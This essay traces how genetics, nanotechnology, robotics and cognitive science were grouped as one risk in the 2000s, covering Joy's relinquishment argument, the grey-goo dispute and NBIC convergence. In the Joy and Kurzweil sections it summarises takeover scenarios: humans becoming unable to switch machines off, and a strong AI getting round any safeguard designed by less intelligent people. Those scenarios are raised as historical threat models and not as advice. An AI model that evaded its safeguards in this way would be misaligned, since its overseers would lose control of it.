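# How Emerging-Technology Risks Were Grouped Together, and How AI Became a Separate Category

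## What it means to group technologies into one risk

Emerging technologies are technologies whose main uses and effects are still to come. Governments, research funders and ethicists usually deal with them in groups. In the 2000s, they often treated genetics, nanotechnology, robotics, information technology and cognitive science as a single subject with a single set of risks, and artificial intelligence (AI) was a minor item within it. A bundled framework is a policy, funding or ethics scheme that groups technologies in this way. AI has since become a separate risk category.

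Two documents, twenty years apart, show how AI became a separate risk category. The U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) set up a federal nanotechnology programme and told its managers to consider societal concerns, including, in the wording of the U.S. Code (2018), the use of nanotechnology in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The survey behind the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) listed "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" separately among 34 global risks. It still grouped biotechnology, quantum computing, geoengineering and brain-computer interfaces in another entry for "frontier technologies", and did not name nanotechnology among the examples.

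### The fields around 2000

Nanotechnology is work with matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. *Bush Signs Nanotechnology Bill*, an InternetNews trade-press report on the 2003 law, gave the scale as 1/100,000 of the width of a hair, or roughly a nanometre. At the time, the word covered two rather different things. One was ordinary laboratory research on materials, surfaces and large molecules, and the other was molecular manufacturing, the American engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to build products atom by atom with programmable machines, which nobody had done.

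Biotechnology uses living things or their parts. Its central technique since the early 1970s has been recombinant DNA, in which researchers join genes from different species and put the result into a host, such as a bacterium, that copies it. By 2000, companies were selling human insulin and pest-resistant crops made this way, and the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA, was mostly complete.

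Cognitive science studies perception, memory, language and reasoning, and draws on psychology, neuroscience, linguistics, philosophy and computer science. It is a slightly odd entry in a list of technologies, included mostly because of what people hoped to build on it. This included devices and drugs for human enhancement, which means improving human abilities beyond what treating illness requires.

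In 2000, AI was a collection of programs that each did one job. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, other systems read handwritten cheques, and expert systems gave advice in narrow fields by following rules that people had written. No program could hold a sensible conversation on whatever subject a user chose. Superhuman AI was a topic for speculation, and people could easily classify it as part of robotics or computing.

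### Three reasons for grouping

People group technologies because they cause harm in the same way, share a scientific base, or fall under one office or budget. People often conflate these reasons, though each requires different evidence.

The World Economic Forum's entry for "biological, chemical or nuclear hazards" groups technologies by harm. Microbiology, chemistry and reactor engineering share fairly little science, but in each field something dangerous can get out, by accident or on purpose, and kill people. A good case for such a grouping would show that the chain of events from release to damage is similar across the fields, and that a safeguard that breaks the chain in one field works in the others. The chain does look similar here, but it is less clear that the safeguards transfer. Among the Forum's respondents on this risk, 84% picked global treaties as one of the most promising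 approaches, which suggests a common remedy. But Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no provisions for verification, partly because biological weapons programmes are harder to identify than nuclear ones. Technologies that cause similar harm can therefore still need different inspection rules.

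For a grouping by shared science, the obvious example is the vision of Mihail Roco, the US National Science Foundation's adviser on nanotechnology. As Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, recount, Roco promoted nanotechnology as the basis of "converging technologies", fields that policy makers expected to merge or to advance by combining with one another. Evidence for this would be common instruments, researchers who publish across the fields, and above all results in one field that speed up work in another. The history gives some reason for caution. The inventors of the scanning tunnelling microscope, which later became a showpiece of nanotechnology, did not mention the word in their 1986 Nobel acceptance speech and placed their work in surface science. (They did mention, at the very end, that the microscope might move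 atoms.)

Even if the technologies share a common science, that is a poor argument for a joint account of their dangers, though it is a good one for a joint research programme. The knowledge behind a dirt-repellent textile might also help somebody build a brain implant, but the two would harm people, if at all, in quite different ways.

The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), the US federal programme that has coordinated nanotechnology research since 2000, is an example of grouping by administrative office. It brought together many ministries and agencies which, Rip and Voß remark, were not known for their willingness to collaborate. Norway offers a clearer example. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) lists a programme that the Research Council of Norway set up in 2002 to study the ethical and social aspects of nanotechnology,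 biotechnology and neurotechnology together. The fields largely took turns within the programme, which concentrated on functional genomics until 2007 and on nanotechnology and new materials from 2008 to 2014. The administrative test for such an arrangement is whether a joint office catches gaps and duplication that separate offices would miss. It may well do so, but that would not show whether the fields are dangerous in the same way.

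The 2003 clause on superhuman AI combines these reasons. It rests on a guess about science, that nanotechnology might help to build such an AI, and it is part of a law about an office and a budget. The clause leaves open the separate question of whether a superhuman AI would cause harm in anything like the way a nanomaterial does.

### Umbrella terms

The evidence for a grouping is often thin, but Rip and Voß offer an explanation for why groupings catch on anyway. They study the "umbrella term", a broad label that links research fields to policy promises and funding, and describe something like a market. On the supply side, scientists present their research as an answer to whatever is on the political agenda. Doing this well brings in money beyond what their disciplines provide and gives interdisciplinary work a protected space. On the demand side, ministries and funding agencies need public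 purposes to justify their budgets, so they look for promising fields to sponsor. Sometimes both sides settle on the same name, which Rip and Voß call "clinching", and after that anyone in the field will find it hard to do without the name.

The decisive event for nanotechnology was President Clinton's announcement of the NNI in early 2000. The word dates from 1974, and several European countries had funded programmes in the 1990s, but many of the scientists involved were happy to call their work materials science or supramolecular chemistry. After the announcement, institutes put "nanotechnology" in their names, and governments began to compare their spending for fear of lagging behind. Publishers had launched 18 "nano" journals by 1998 and 165 by 2010. Products came much more slowly. Rip and Voß describe a funding race without an innovation race, in which venture capitalists started to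 withdraw after the first enthusiasm. *Nanotechnology* (2014) describes nanotechnology as a brand as well as a scientific frontier.

Critics also benefit from the label, although this is more an inference from Rip and Voß's history than a claim they make. A single name gives critics one thing to question and one budget to make demands on. In the Netherlands, a national nanotechnology consortium faced political pressure to spend 15% of its budget on research related to possible risks. A similar demand on supramolecular chemistry is hard to imagine. Social scientists who study the field are in a similar position to critics. Rip and Voß concede that studying an umbrella term strengthens it, even when scholars deconstruct it.

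Grouping technologies under one label blurs the debate about risk. Once money depends on a label, people fight over what belongs under it, and after 2000 the nanotechnology mainstream excluded Drexler's molecular manufacturing by calling it science fiction. Later users of the word see little of those fights. They ask whether "nanotechnology" is safe, as though one answer could cover reinforced tyres, experimental medicines and imaginary self-copying machines. The European Commission began using the plural, "nanosciences and nanotechnologies", which Rip and Voß interpret as a response to the problems the singular had caused in debates about risk and regulation.

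### The Collingridge dilemma

Labels of this kind usually arrive before there is much to regulate, which presents a well-known difficulty. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described it in 1980 in a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). While a technology is young, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow". This is mostly because of habits and interests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and that groups with a stake in its continuance form and obstruct control.

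Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation constantly cite Collingridge's dilemma but engage much less with his proposed response. He wanted decisions that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong, and technologies that tolerate error, rather than better prediction. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options open so that they don't depend on any one of them. For instance, a system of many small units is easier to change than a few huge plants with specialised infrastructure.

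In Genus and Stirling's account, he argued that the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes may be knowledge about a class of similar decisions, even when nobody yet has working knowledge of the technology in question. This is probably the best case for grouping technologies together, because a regulator can draw on experience with older technologies before anyone has experience with the new one. That experience is useful only if the technologies cause harm and lock people in in similar ways, which a shared budget line does not ensure.

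### Two precedents from genetics

When officials and ethicists of the 2000s borrowed, they had two American models from genetics close at hand.

The older one is the Asilomar meeting. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg was joining DNA from different sources, including SV40, a virus that carries tumour genes. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that such DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in laboratories and in the human gut, so Berg held off. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg and other scientists published an open letter in July 1974 asking for a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, and researchers everywhere observed it. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, with some lawyers and 16 journalists, met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California to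 decide whether to lift it.

Participants at the Asilomar conference decided, though not unanimously, that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead under safeguards. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, urged caution because little was known about the risks, and proposed matching containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. They set out four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than laboratory coats and no eating at the bench, while the highest required air locks, negative pressure and a shower on the way out. For riskier work they added a biological barrier, using bacteria and carrier DNA that could barely multiply outside the laboratory. The rules were to be stricter at the start and to change as knowledge grew. A few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens,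 were to be postponed.

This is close to what Collingridge would recommend five years later. Although the scientists at Asilomar met under one label, they sorted experiments by where the DNA came from and what it might do in its new host, rather than treating them all as one risk.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976. Looking back after fifty years, Imperiale and Casadevall call the result a remarkable success and judge that the fears of monstrous microbes were greatly overstated; the NIH later loosened many of the rules. They also note a long-running criticism about whether all the right people took part. Some of the success surely came from favourable conditions. The meeting dealt with one family of techniques, and the NIH funded the vast majority of the projects, so it could enforce its guidelines by withholding money, without any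 new law. Few later technologies have had a single funder with that much control.

The other model is ELSI, short for research on the ethical, legal and social implications of a technology, usually paid for by the programme that develops it. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, started it in October 1988. At the press conference on his appointment to lead the Human Genome Project at the NIH, he announced, "suddenly and unexpectedly" in the words of *Adapt or perish*, that the project would pay for such research itself. Dolan and colleagues describe how it was funded. The NIH genome centre gave ELSI grants 3% of its annual budget and raised this to 5% in 1991. The Department of Energy, the other main US agency in the project, set aside 3% after Senator Al Gore pressed one of its officials at a hearing. In 1993 Congress required the NIH centre by law to set aside "not less than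 5 percent". By the end of fiscal year 1999 the two agencies had together spent more than $76 million on ELSI.

The programme had secure funding but limited independence. In 1996 Lori Andrews, the law professor who chaired its working group, resigned in protest at interference after Watson's successor, Francis Collins, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics. Collins replied that the group was not a free-standing commission and that its autonomy had limits. The sociologist Troy Duster, who stepped in for Andrews, thought it absurd to spend 95% on sequencing and 5% on its consequences, and asked, "What about 50:50?" *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes Watson on the programme's use: "It kept us from being attacked". According to *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher objected that ELSI researchers studied downstream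 social effects and did too little to steer the science itself.

The idea still spread. The European Union introduced its own version, ELSA (with "aspects" replacing "implications"), in 1994, and the NNI later adopted the American one. A set-aside is easy to copy because a programme only has to reserve a percentage of its budget.

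## Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as one danger, 2000–2005

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, is the best-known attempt to group emerging technologies by the harm they could do. Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) endangered humanity in the same way. He included AI under robotics, as whatever would make the robots intelligent, rather than as a separate category.

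Joy traced his alarm to autumn 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference and read part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book, which predicted that humans would merge with machines. Until then he had thought of sentient robots as science fiction. In the summer of 1999 a physicist, Brosl Hasslacher, told him that electronics built from individual molecules had become practical. Joy had expected progress in computer chips to reach physical limits around 2010, but now he thought it could continue for another thirty years. Machines of 2030 might then be a million times as powerful as a personal computer of 2000, enough for a robot with human-level intelligence. The same news revived his belief in Drexler's molecular manufacturing, which physicists had earlier talked him out of, so he now thought two of his three dangers, robotics and nanotechnology, could arrive within a few decades.

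### From self-replication to small groups

Joy based his argument on self-replication. A bomb goes off once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many". Engineered organisms, nanoscale robots and intelligent robots could all copy themselves, so a small accident or attack could grow with no further effort from anyone. He had seen a mild version of this in 25 years of work on computer networks, where runaway copying can take down a service, but the damage from the new technologies would be physical.

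He thought that someone who wanted to cause mass destruction with GNR would need only knowledge. Building a nuclear weapon had required closely guarded information and raw materials that were effectively unavailable, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to be large operations. He called the new danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", and pointed out that people can copy ideas freely but have to mine and refine uranium.

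Governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical (NBC) weapons, mostly in their own laboratories. Joy's last premise was that companies were doing almost all the development of GNR, for markets that promised to be enormous. He thought each advance would be small, sensible and profitable, but that together they would add up to great and dangerous power. From these premises, he concluded that individuals and small groups would soon be able to cause destruction on a scale previously possible only for states.

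Biology is on both lists, as the B in NBC and the G in GNR, and contagious germs have always copied themselves. Self-replication therefore cannot distinguish 21st-century weapons from 20th-century ones. The difference would be how little equipment and money an attacker needs. Joy wrote that destructive self-replication should worry people most of all, but the argument depends more on the premise about knowledge than on the one about copying.

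He took his estimates of humanity's chances of survival from other people. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". These are educated guesses at best, and neither isolates the risk from the three technologies.

### The case for relinquishment

Joy considered defending against the technologies and decided that it would not work. Drexler had proposed a shield of nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that such a shield might attack the biosphere itself, like an autoimmune disease. He extended the objection to genetics and robotics in a couple of sentences, arguing that shields could not be ready in time and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the original threat. This is the least developed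 part of the essay. For example, vaccines are a shield against engineered germs, and he did not explain why improving them would be as dangerous as an epidemic.

Having ruled out defence, he saw relinquishment as the only realistic option, which meant deliberately giving up certain technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His precedents were the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons and the 1972 and 1993 conventions banning biological and chemical weapons. By his account, the Americans had realised that such weapons took enormous effort to invent but were easy for others to copy, so inventing them would end up arming rogue states and terrorists. This reasoning would apply even more strongly to GNR weapons if they did consist mostly of knowledge. He contrasted this with the nuclear case, in which the 1946 Baruch Plan for international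 control failed and both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs by 1955.

Joy recognised that the difficulty was verification. He suggested that verification gets harder in proportion to how hard it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. Nuclear technology had been fairly easy to verify because its military and commercial uses were reasonably separable and tests released measurable radioactivity. The uses of GNR could not be separated that way, so inspectors would have to examine commercial laboratories and computer networks, and companies would need new protection for their intellectual property. Scientists would also have to swear something like a Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

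Joy wanted a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale. The Biological Weapons Convention had no verification provisions, so there was little to build on. The states that signed it had also given up weapons with no commercial market, whereas limits on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would have affected medicines, crops and computer chips. In the technology press, The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* soon called the essay a landmark but its verification scheme not very practical.

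### How well the three technologies fitted in 2000

Joy was writing about technologies he expected by 2020 or 2030, and those that existed in 2000 had much less in common. Within weeks, John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000), taking the technologies one at a time. They wrote that public opposition was already hurting genetic engineering commercially, that nanotechnology was "still almost wholly on the drawing board", and that robots could not learn in any significant way. *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (Toth-Fejel, 2000), an engineer's line-by-line reply, added that nobody had built a self-replicating machine in the half century since the mathematician John von Neumann described one.

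| Joy's criterion | Genetics | Nanotechnology | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies itself | Yes, as all living cells do | No; assemblers existed only as designs and simulations | No |
| Needs only knowledge | Partly; gene splicing was routine, but weapons programmes had been large | Unknown; nobody knew how to build an assembler | No; robots needed factories, and intelligent ones needed computers that did not exist |
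| Companies lead | Largely for crops and drugs, though public money paid for the Human Genome Project | Partly; governments were paying for much of the research | Partly; companies sold industrial and toy robots, and universities did much of the research |
| A small group could cause mass destruction | Plausible within years | No | No |

Genetics comes close to meeting all of the criteria, but nanotechnology and robotics meet one at most, and only in part. The grouping was therefore mostly a forecast in 2000. It depended on working assemblers arriving within about twenty years and intelligent robots by about 2030, and either prediction could fail without the other. This does not refute Joy, who wanted people to act before the danger was plain. By Collingridge's reasoning, he would have lost the argument if he had waited.

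### What Joy feared from intelligent robots

Self-replication was also only a small part of what Joy feared from robots. The passages that first disturbed him describe machines that could do harm without copying themselves, though he did write that an intelligent robot would be a small step from a "robot species" that makes evolved copies of itself.

One was by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, whom Kurzweil had quoted at length. In Kaczynski's first scenario, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better. Nobody seizes power, but society becomes so complicated that no human could run it, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". In his alternative scenario, control stays with a tiny human elite who own the large systems and no longer need anyone else's labour. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some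 merit in his reasoning.

Joy found support for this worry in a book by Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec compared humans to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out within a few thousand years after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. He argued that robot-run industries would compete for matter, energy and space, and bid up their prices until ordinary people could not afford to live. Joy also worried about people who hoped to become immortal by downloading their minds into machines, because he doubted that the result would be human.

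These fears are about competence, dependence and ownership, which safeguards against an escaped organism don't address. An air lock, for example, can't help a society that can no longer manage without its machines. The elite scenario also conflicts with the rest of the essay. Joy mainly argues that too many people will have destructive power, but in this scenario too few people have control. Restricting knowledge might reduce the first danger and make the second worse.

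### The early replies

Kurzweil had supplied much of the material for Joy's essay and defended him against people who thought the technologies impossible, but he objected to the remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that nobody could give up nanotechnology as a single field, because many separate projects were reaching it through miniaturisation. He warned that a ban would drive the work underground, leave only terrorists and other irresponsible people with the expertise, and deny treatment to millions of people with cancer and other diseases. He wrote that he and Joy disagreed over the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how broadly it should apply.

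Kurzweil's own version was narrow. He supported a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, that researchers should not build anything able to replicate in a natural environment. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book by the nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, traces such rules back through workshops in the 1990s to Drexler's first book. Kurzweil also favoured Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a nanomachine has to fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, so the copying stops if the server stops sending them. Kurzweil noted that this is impossible for living things because every cell carries its own instructions, so the safeguard could not be applied to genetics.

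He relied on defensive research to deal with everything that narrow bans would miss, and he cited computer viruses as evidence that it could work. People had once feared that self-copying programs would wreck computer networks, but an "immune system" of antivirus software had developed, and he put the damage at less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses do not kill people, and answered that this makes people more willing to release them and everyone else more relaxed about stopping them. That may be true, but antivirus companies learn from infections that have already happened, and anyone defending against a lethal replicator might not get a second attempt.

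Max More, a philosopher and head of the Extropy Institute, which promoted using technology to overcome human limits, rejected relinquishment more completely. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he argued that six billion people would never agree to it, since the world had failed to contain nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. If only responsible countries gave up the technologies, he said, they would be left unprotected against irresponsible ones. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster instead, so that they would have the best defences.

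More objected to relinquishment on ethical grounds. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and the possible loss from disbelief is infinite. More argued that Joy's bet looked good only because Joy had left out the sick and everyone who would die of old age in the meantime. He also raised an objection that new evidence about risk would not settle. Even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he said, it might still be wrong, because he valued searching for knowledge and overcoming human limits above mere survival.

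He dismissed genetic engineering as insignificant compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, although it was the only one of the three that anyone could then have used to make something dangerous. In the same essay, he remarked that AI seemed to get further away with every advance.

Brown and Duguid did not dispute that Joy had found real problems, but they accused him of tunnel vision because he followed each technology to its conclusion without considering the people around it. They recalled that enthusiasts in the 1950s had predicted a small nuclear plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours nearly halted that programme. Genetically modified crops had also looked unstoppable until consumers boycotted them and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. They said futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were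 trivial. A later version, *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), repeated the argument and also accepted that self-replication posed a profound challenge.

This argument is strong against Joy's premise about companies, because society has many ways to slow down a company that needs customers, permits and investors. It is much weaker against his conclusion about small groups, since somebody making a pathogen in secret doesn't need customers. Their reassurance about robots rested on the observation that the machines of 2000 lacked common sense and could not learn, so it would hold only as long as that remained true.

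### The dispute over grey goo

Nanotechnology's place in the trio depended on a single scenario, grey goo, in which self-replicating nanomachines accidentally consume the living world. That scenario came under attack from two sides between 2001 and 2004. Drexler had described it in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he wrote that artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything might outcompete real ones, spread like pollen, and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) quotes another line from the book, in which Drexler named "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" together as basic threats to life. By "assembler" he meant a device that builds things by guiding reactive molecules into exact positions. He had thus paired nanotechnology with AI fourteen years before Joy.

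Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and was a leading advocate of the US nanotechnology programme, thought assemblers were impossible. In his September 2001 *Scientific American* article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he wrote that such robots would "never" arrive and gave two reasons. To control a reaction, an assembler would have to hold every atom involved, but a space a nanometre across has no room for that many manipulators (the "fat fingers" problem). The atoms would also stick to the manipulator, so it often could not release them in the right place (the "sticky fingers" problem).

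Drexler answered with an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003 with three further letters. He wrote that his assemblers had no such fingers. Like enzymes, they would bring whole reactive molecules together to react by ordinary chemistry. Smalley replied that enzymes need water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel or silicon crystals. If Drexler had a chemistry as precise as an enzyme's that worked without water, it was one that "has eluded us for centuries". Drexler then explained that he did not have enzymes in mind either. He pictured a desktop factory with computers, conveyors and positioning arms, in which exact positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley thought this naive. He granted that pushing two molecules together will usually produce some reaction, but said it would seldom be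 the desired one, and that the products that could be made reliably this way would form "a very, very short list".

The dispute depended mainly on that last point, which neither man had the experiments to settle. The New Atlantis (2004) judged that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. That is fair, but the lack of a refutation is weak evidence that a machine can be built. By 2026 researchers had used scanning probe microscopes to build a few very small structures with atomic precision, but they still had no systematic way to combine such parts into larger systems. Freitas and Merkle argue separately that Smalley's two objections concern positioning molecules, not self-replication. Bacteria, for example, replicate without using mechanical fingers to position molecules.

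The quarrel was also about money and public opinion. The Foresight Institute, which was not a neutral party, maintains that Smalley attacked assemblers because he feared that Joy's essay would endanger government funding. He was fairly open about this worry. Baum reports that Smalley believed talk of dangers threatened public support, and in his final letter he described reading thirty essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. This motive helps explain why he was so keen to call the machines impossible rather than a distant prospect, though it does not make his chemistry wrong.

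In 2004 Drexler himself withdrew much of the support for grey goo. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology accepted that runaway replicators were physically possible but argued that molecular manufacturing did not need them. A desktop factory could make products, including parts for more factories, so production could still grow exponentially, but the machinery would not need to move about, feed on natural materials or evolve. Drexler (2004) wrote in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that systems that do not self-replicate would be simpler and more efficient. He complained that the fear of grey goo had drawn attention away from more serious matters such as strategic competition.

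Smalley and Drexler disagreed about whether self-replicating nanobots were possible, but both of their positions weakened Joy's grouping. Smalley held that such a nanobot could not exist. Drexler held that building one would take deliberate effort, and that the likelier danger was a country suddenly able to produce cheap, advanced weapons, which is an arms control problem and has little in common with an escaped germ. On either view, genetics was the only one of the three technologies in which self-replication was inherent.

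### Kurzweil's ranking of 2005

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil kept genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together as three overlapping revolutions, but put them in chronological order. He used "robotics" to mean strong AI, or human-level AI. He thought the danger from genetics was already present, because a terrorist might engineer a virus that was deadly, easy to catch and slow to cause symptoms. He expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s and human-level AI to arrive by the end of that decade.

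Kurzweil did not think that Phoenix and Drexler had eliminated the danger of grey goo. Armies might want replicating nanobots, a determined attacker could remove the safeguards, and a defensive system might itself have to replicate to keep up. To estimate how fast the goo could spread, he assumed that all living matter contains 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms and a nanobot about 10⁶, so 10³⁹ nanobots would use up all the carbon. A single nanobot reaches that number after about 130 doublings, which take roughly three and a half hours at 100 seconds each. An error of a factor of a thousand in either carbon figure changes the answer by only ten doublings, or 17 minutes. The estimate depends much more on the assumption that every nanobot always has fresh carbon within reach. Kurzweil dropped that assumption because such small machines travel slowly, and thought that weeks was more realistic. An attacker could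 avoid this delay by first spreading the nanobots thinly over the whole planet, after which the destruction would take only about ninety minutes.

Kurzweil considered each technology more dangerous than the one before it, but also the defence against it. Antiviral nanobots would end the threat from engineered viruses, and strong AI would end the threat from hostile nanobots, but nothing would defend against strong AI. The broadcast architecture works because a nanomachine is not intelligent enough to get its instructions another way, but an intelligent system could get around that barrier or any other designed by less intelligent people. Bill Hibbard's *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* quotes Kurzweil's conclusion that "there is no purely technical strategy that is workable". For viruses, Kurzweil wanted a crash programme of defensive research, which he also urged on Congress.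 His proposal for AI, which he admitted was vague, was that society cultivate tolerance, liberty and respect for knowledge, and leave development to an open market, in the hope that machines so closely interwoven with human life would absorb its values.

Kurzweil still grouped AI with genetics and nanotechnology, but he thought its intelligence made it dangerous, and the remedies he recommended for the other two did not apply to it. Hibbard found this position inconsistent. Kurzweil distrusted government control of AI, the technology he considered hardest to defend against, yet on 17 October 2005 he and Joy published an article in the *New York Times* arguing against releasing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Hibbard wanted AI to be regulated by collective agreement, as democracies already regulate other dangerous technologies.

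## Nano-bio-info-cogno convergence in the United States and Europe, 2001–2008

In December 2001, twenty months after Joy's essay appeared, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Department of Commerce held a workshop on nearly the same technologies, with the aim of speeding up their development. The participants came from government, universities and industry. Mihail Roco, who advised the NSF on nanotechnology, and William Bainbridge, a sociologist on its staff, edited the contributions as *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002). The four fields were nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, and their initials, NBIC, soon became the name for the idea that they were converging.

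### The argument from the nanoscale

Roco and Bainbridge held that each of the four fields was advancing quickly and that they "must combine in order to advance most rapidly", according to *Converging Technologies and their impact on the Social Sciences and Humanities* (Andler, Barthelmé et al., 2008), an EU-funded study of the movement. The case for combining them was that instruments able to measure and arrange matter at a scale of nanometres should be useful in all four, since genes are molecules, nerve cells signal to each other with molecules, and computer chips store bits in ever smaller structures. Roco and Bainbridge named atoms, genes, neurons and bits as the building blocks of future technology. A Canadian foresight report of 2003 went further, suggesting that at the nanoscale such things become "conceptually interchangeable".

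This is a reasonable argument about instruments but a weak one about explanations. The body of a neuron is thousands of times wider than a nanometre, and a bit is a unit of information with no particular size. Someone who knew what a chip's atoms were doing would still not know what program it was running.

Roco and Bainbridge drew the relationship as a tetrahedron with one field at each corner. Each of the six edges stands for a pair of fields, each of the four faces for a trio, and the solid for all four together. The fields have equal standing in the figure, but the argument puts nanotechnology first because the other three meet at the nanoscale. *Carried Away with Convergence*, a hostile summer 2003 editorial in The New Atlantis, quotes one contributor, the futurist James Canton, who thought convergence would end "the tyranny of reductionism" in science. Andler and colleagues consider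 the American programme itself reductionist, because it promised a new unity of science by tracing virtually everything down to the nanoscale.

The editors sorted the volume's roughly seventy papers by purpose rather than by technology, under five themes: human cognition and communication, health and physical capabilities, group and societal outcomes, national security, and the unification of science and education. Looking only about twenty years ahead, the contributors expected fast connections between brains and machines to change factory work, driving, warfare and sport. One contributor proposed a sixth sense for quickly taking in a whole book, so that its contents would become part of what the reader knew. Another proposal, "The Communicator," would remove barriers of language, distance, disability and unequal knowledge. To achieve these goals, the contributors wanted a national research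 initiative, a school curriculum that integrated the sciences from the earliest grades, and professional societies with broader definitions of their fields.

The military theme took up thirty-odd pages and included equipment for individual soldiers, uncrewed combat vehicles and defences against chemical and biological attack. The workshop met less than three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which probably explains some of the military emphasis. Andler and colleagues mention that Europeans had reservations about this emphasis, though other parts of the concept were well received abroad.

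### Where intelligent machines fitted in

AI belonged partly to information technology and partly to cognitive science, and had no corner of the tetrahedron to itself. Andler and colleagues observe that the initiators defined cognitive science unusually, as two unconnected fields, brain science and a kind of AI that borrows from the study of the mind. This definition left out psychology, although cognitive science had developed largely to pursue psychology's questions with new methods.

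The contributors presented intelligent machines almost entirely as a benefit. They forecast that robots and software agents would become far more useful because they would work on principles compatible with human goals, awareness and personality. Later researchers would treat that compatibility as a difficult problem. A short verse in the volume describes how the four fields would work together: cognitive scientists think of something, nanotechnologists build it, biologists implement it, and the information technology people "monitor and control it". No one in the verse monitors or controls computing itself.

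Several contributors were more interested in moving human minds into machines than in building artificial minds. Warren Robinett, a computer scientist, wondered whether a person needs a traditional body to be human, but concluded that the transfer "could be done" and looked forward to immortality, instant learning and travel at the speed of light. Joy had considered the same prospect in 2000 and doubted that the result would be human.

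One passage in the volume predicts that wholly new ethical principles may govern areas of radical change, such as the role of robots in society, brain implants, and cloning. It forecasts how customs would adapt and is hardly a warning. The warnings came from outside the volume. A month after it was published, the technology news site CNET reported that some people worried that "supersmart robots" or genetically modified organisms might do more harm than good.

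### A promise in place of a danger

The NBIC list includes all three of Joy's technologies, with robotics split between computing and cognitive science. Joy had grouped them by the harm they could do and wanted society to give some of them up. Roco and Bainbridge grouped them because they expected each to advance the others, so the natural response was to fund them jointly.

The NBIC contributors saw delay as the one large danger. According to The New Atlantis, early versions of the report warned that recent economic, political and violent turmoil showed that the world was unstable, and that people who failed to set a bold course might fall victim to "unpredictable catastrophe". Later versions omitted the passage. Joy had also believed that time was short, but he had concluded that research had to stop rather than speed up.

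A grouping based on promise is also harder to test. Joy's grouping could be challenged on the facts, as the dispute over grey goo showed. It is hard to think of a result that would have damaged NBIC in the same way, because a field that had not yet produced a breakthrough might still produce one later.

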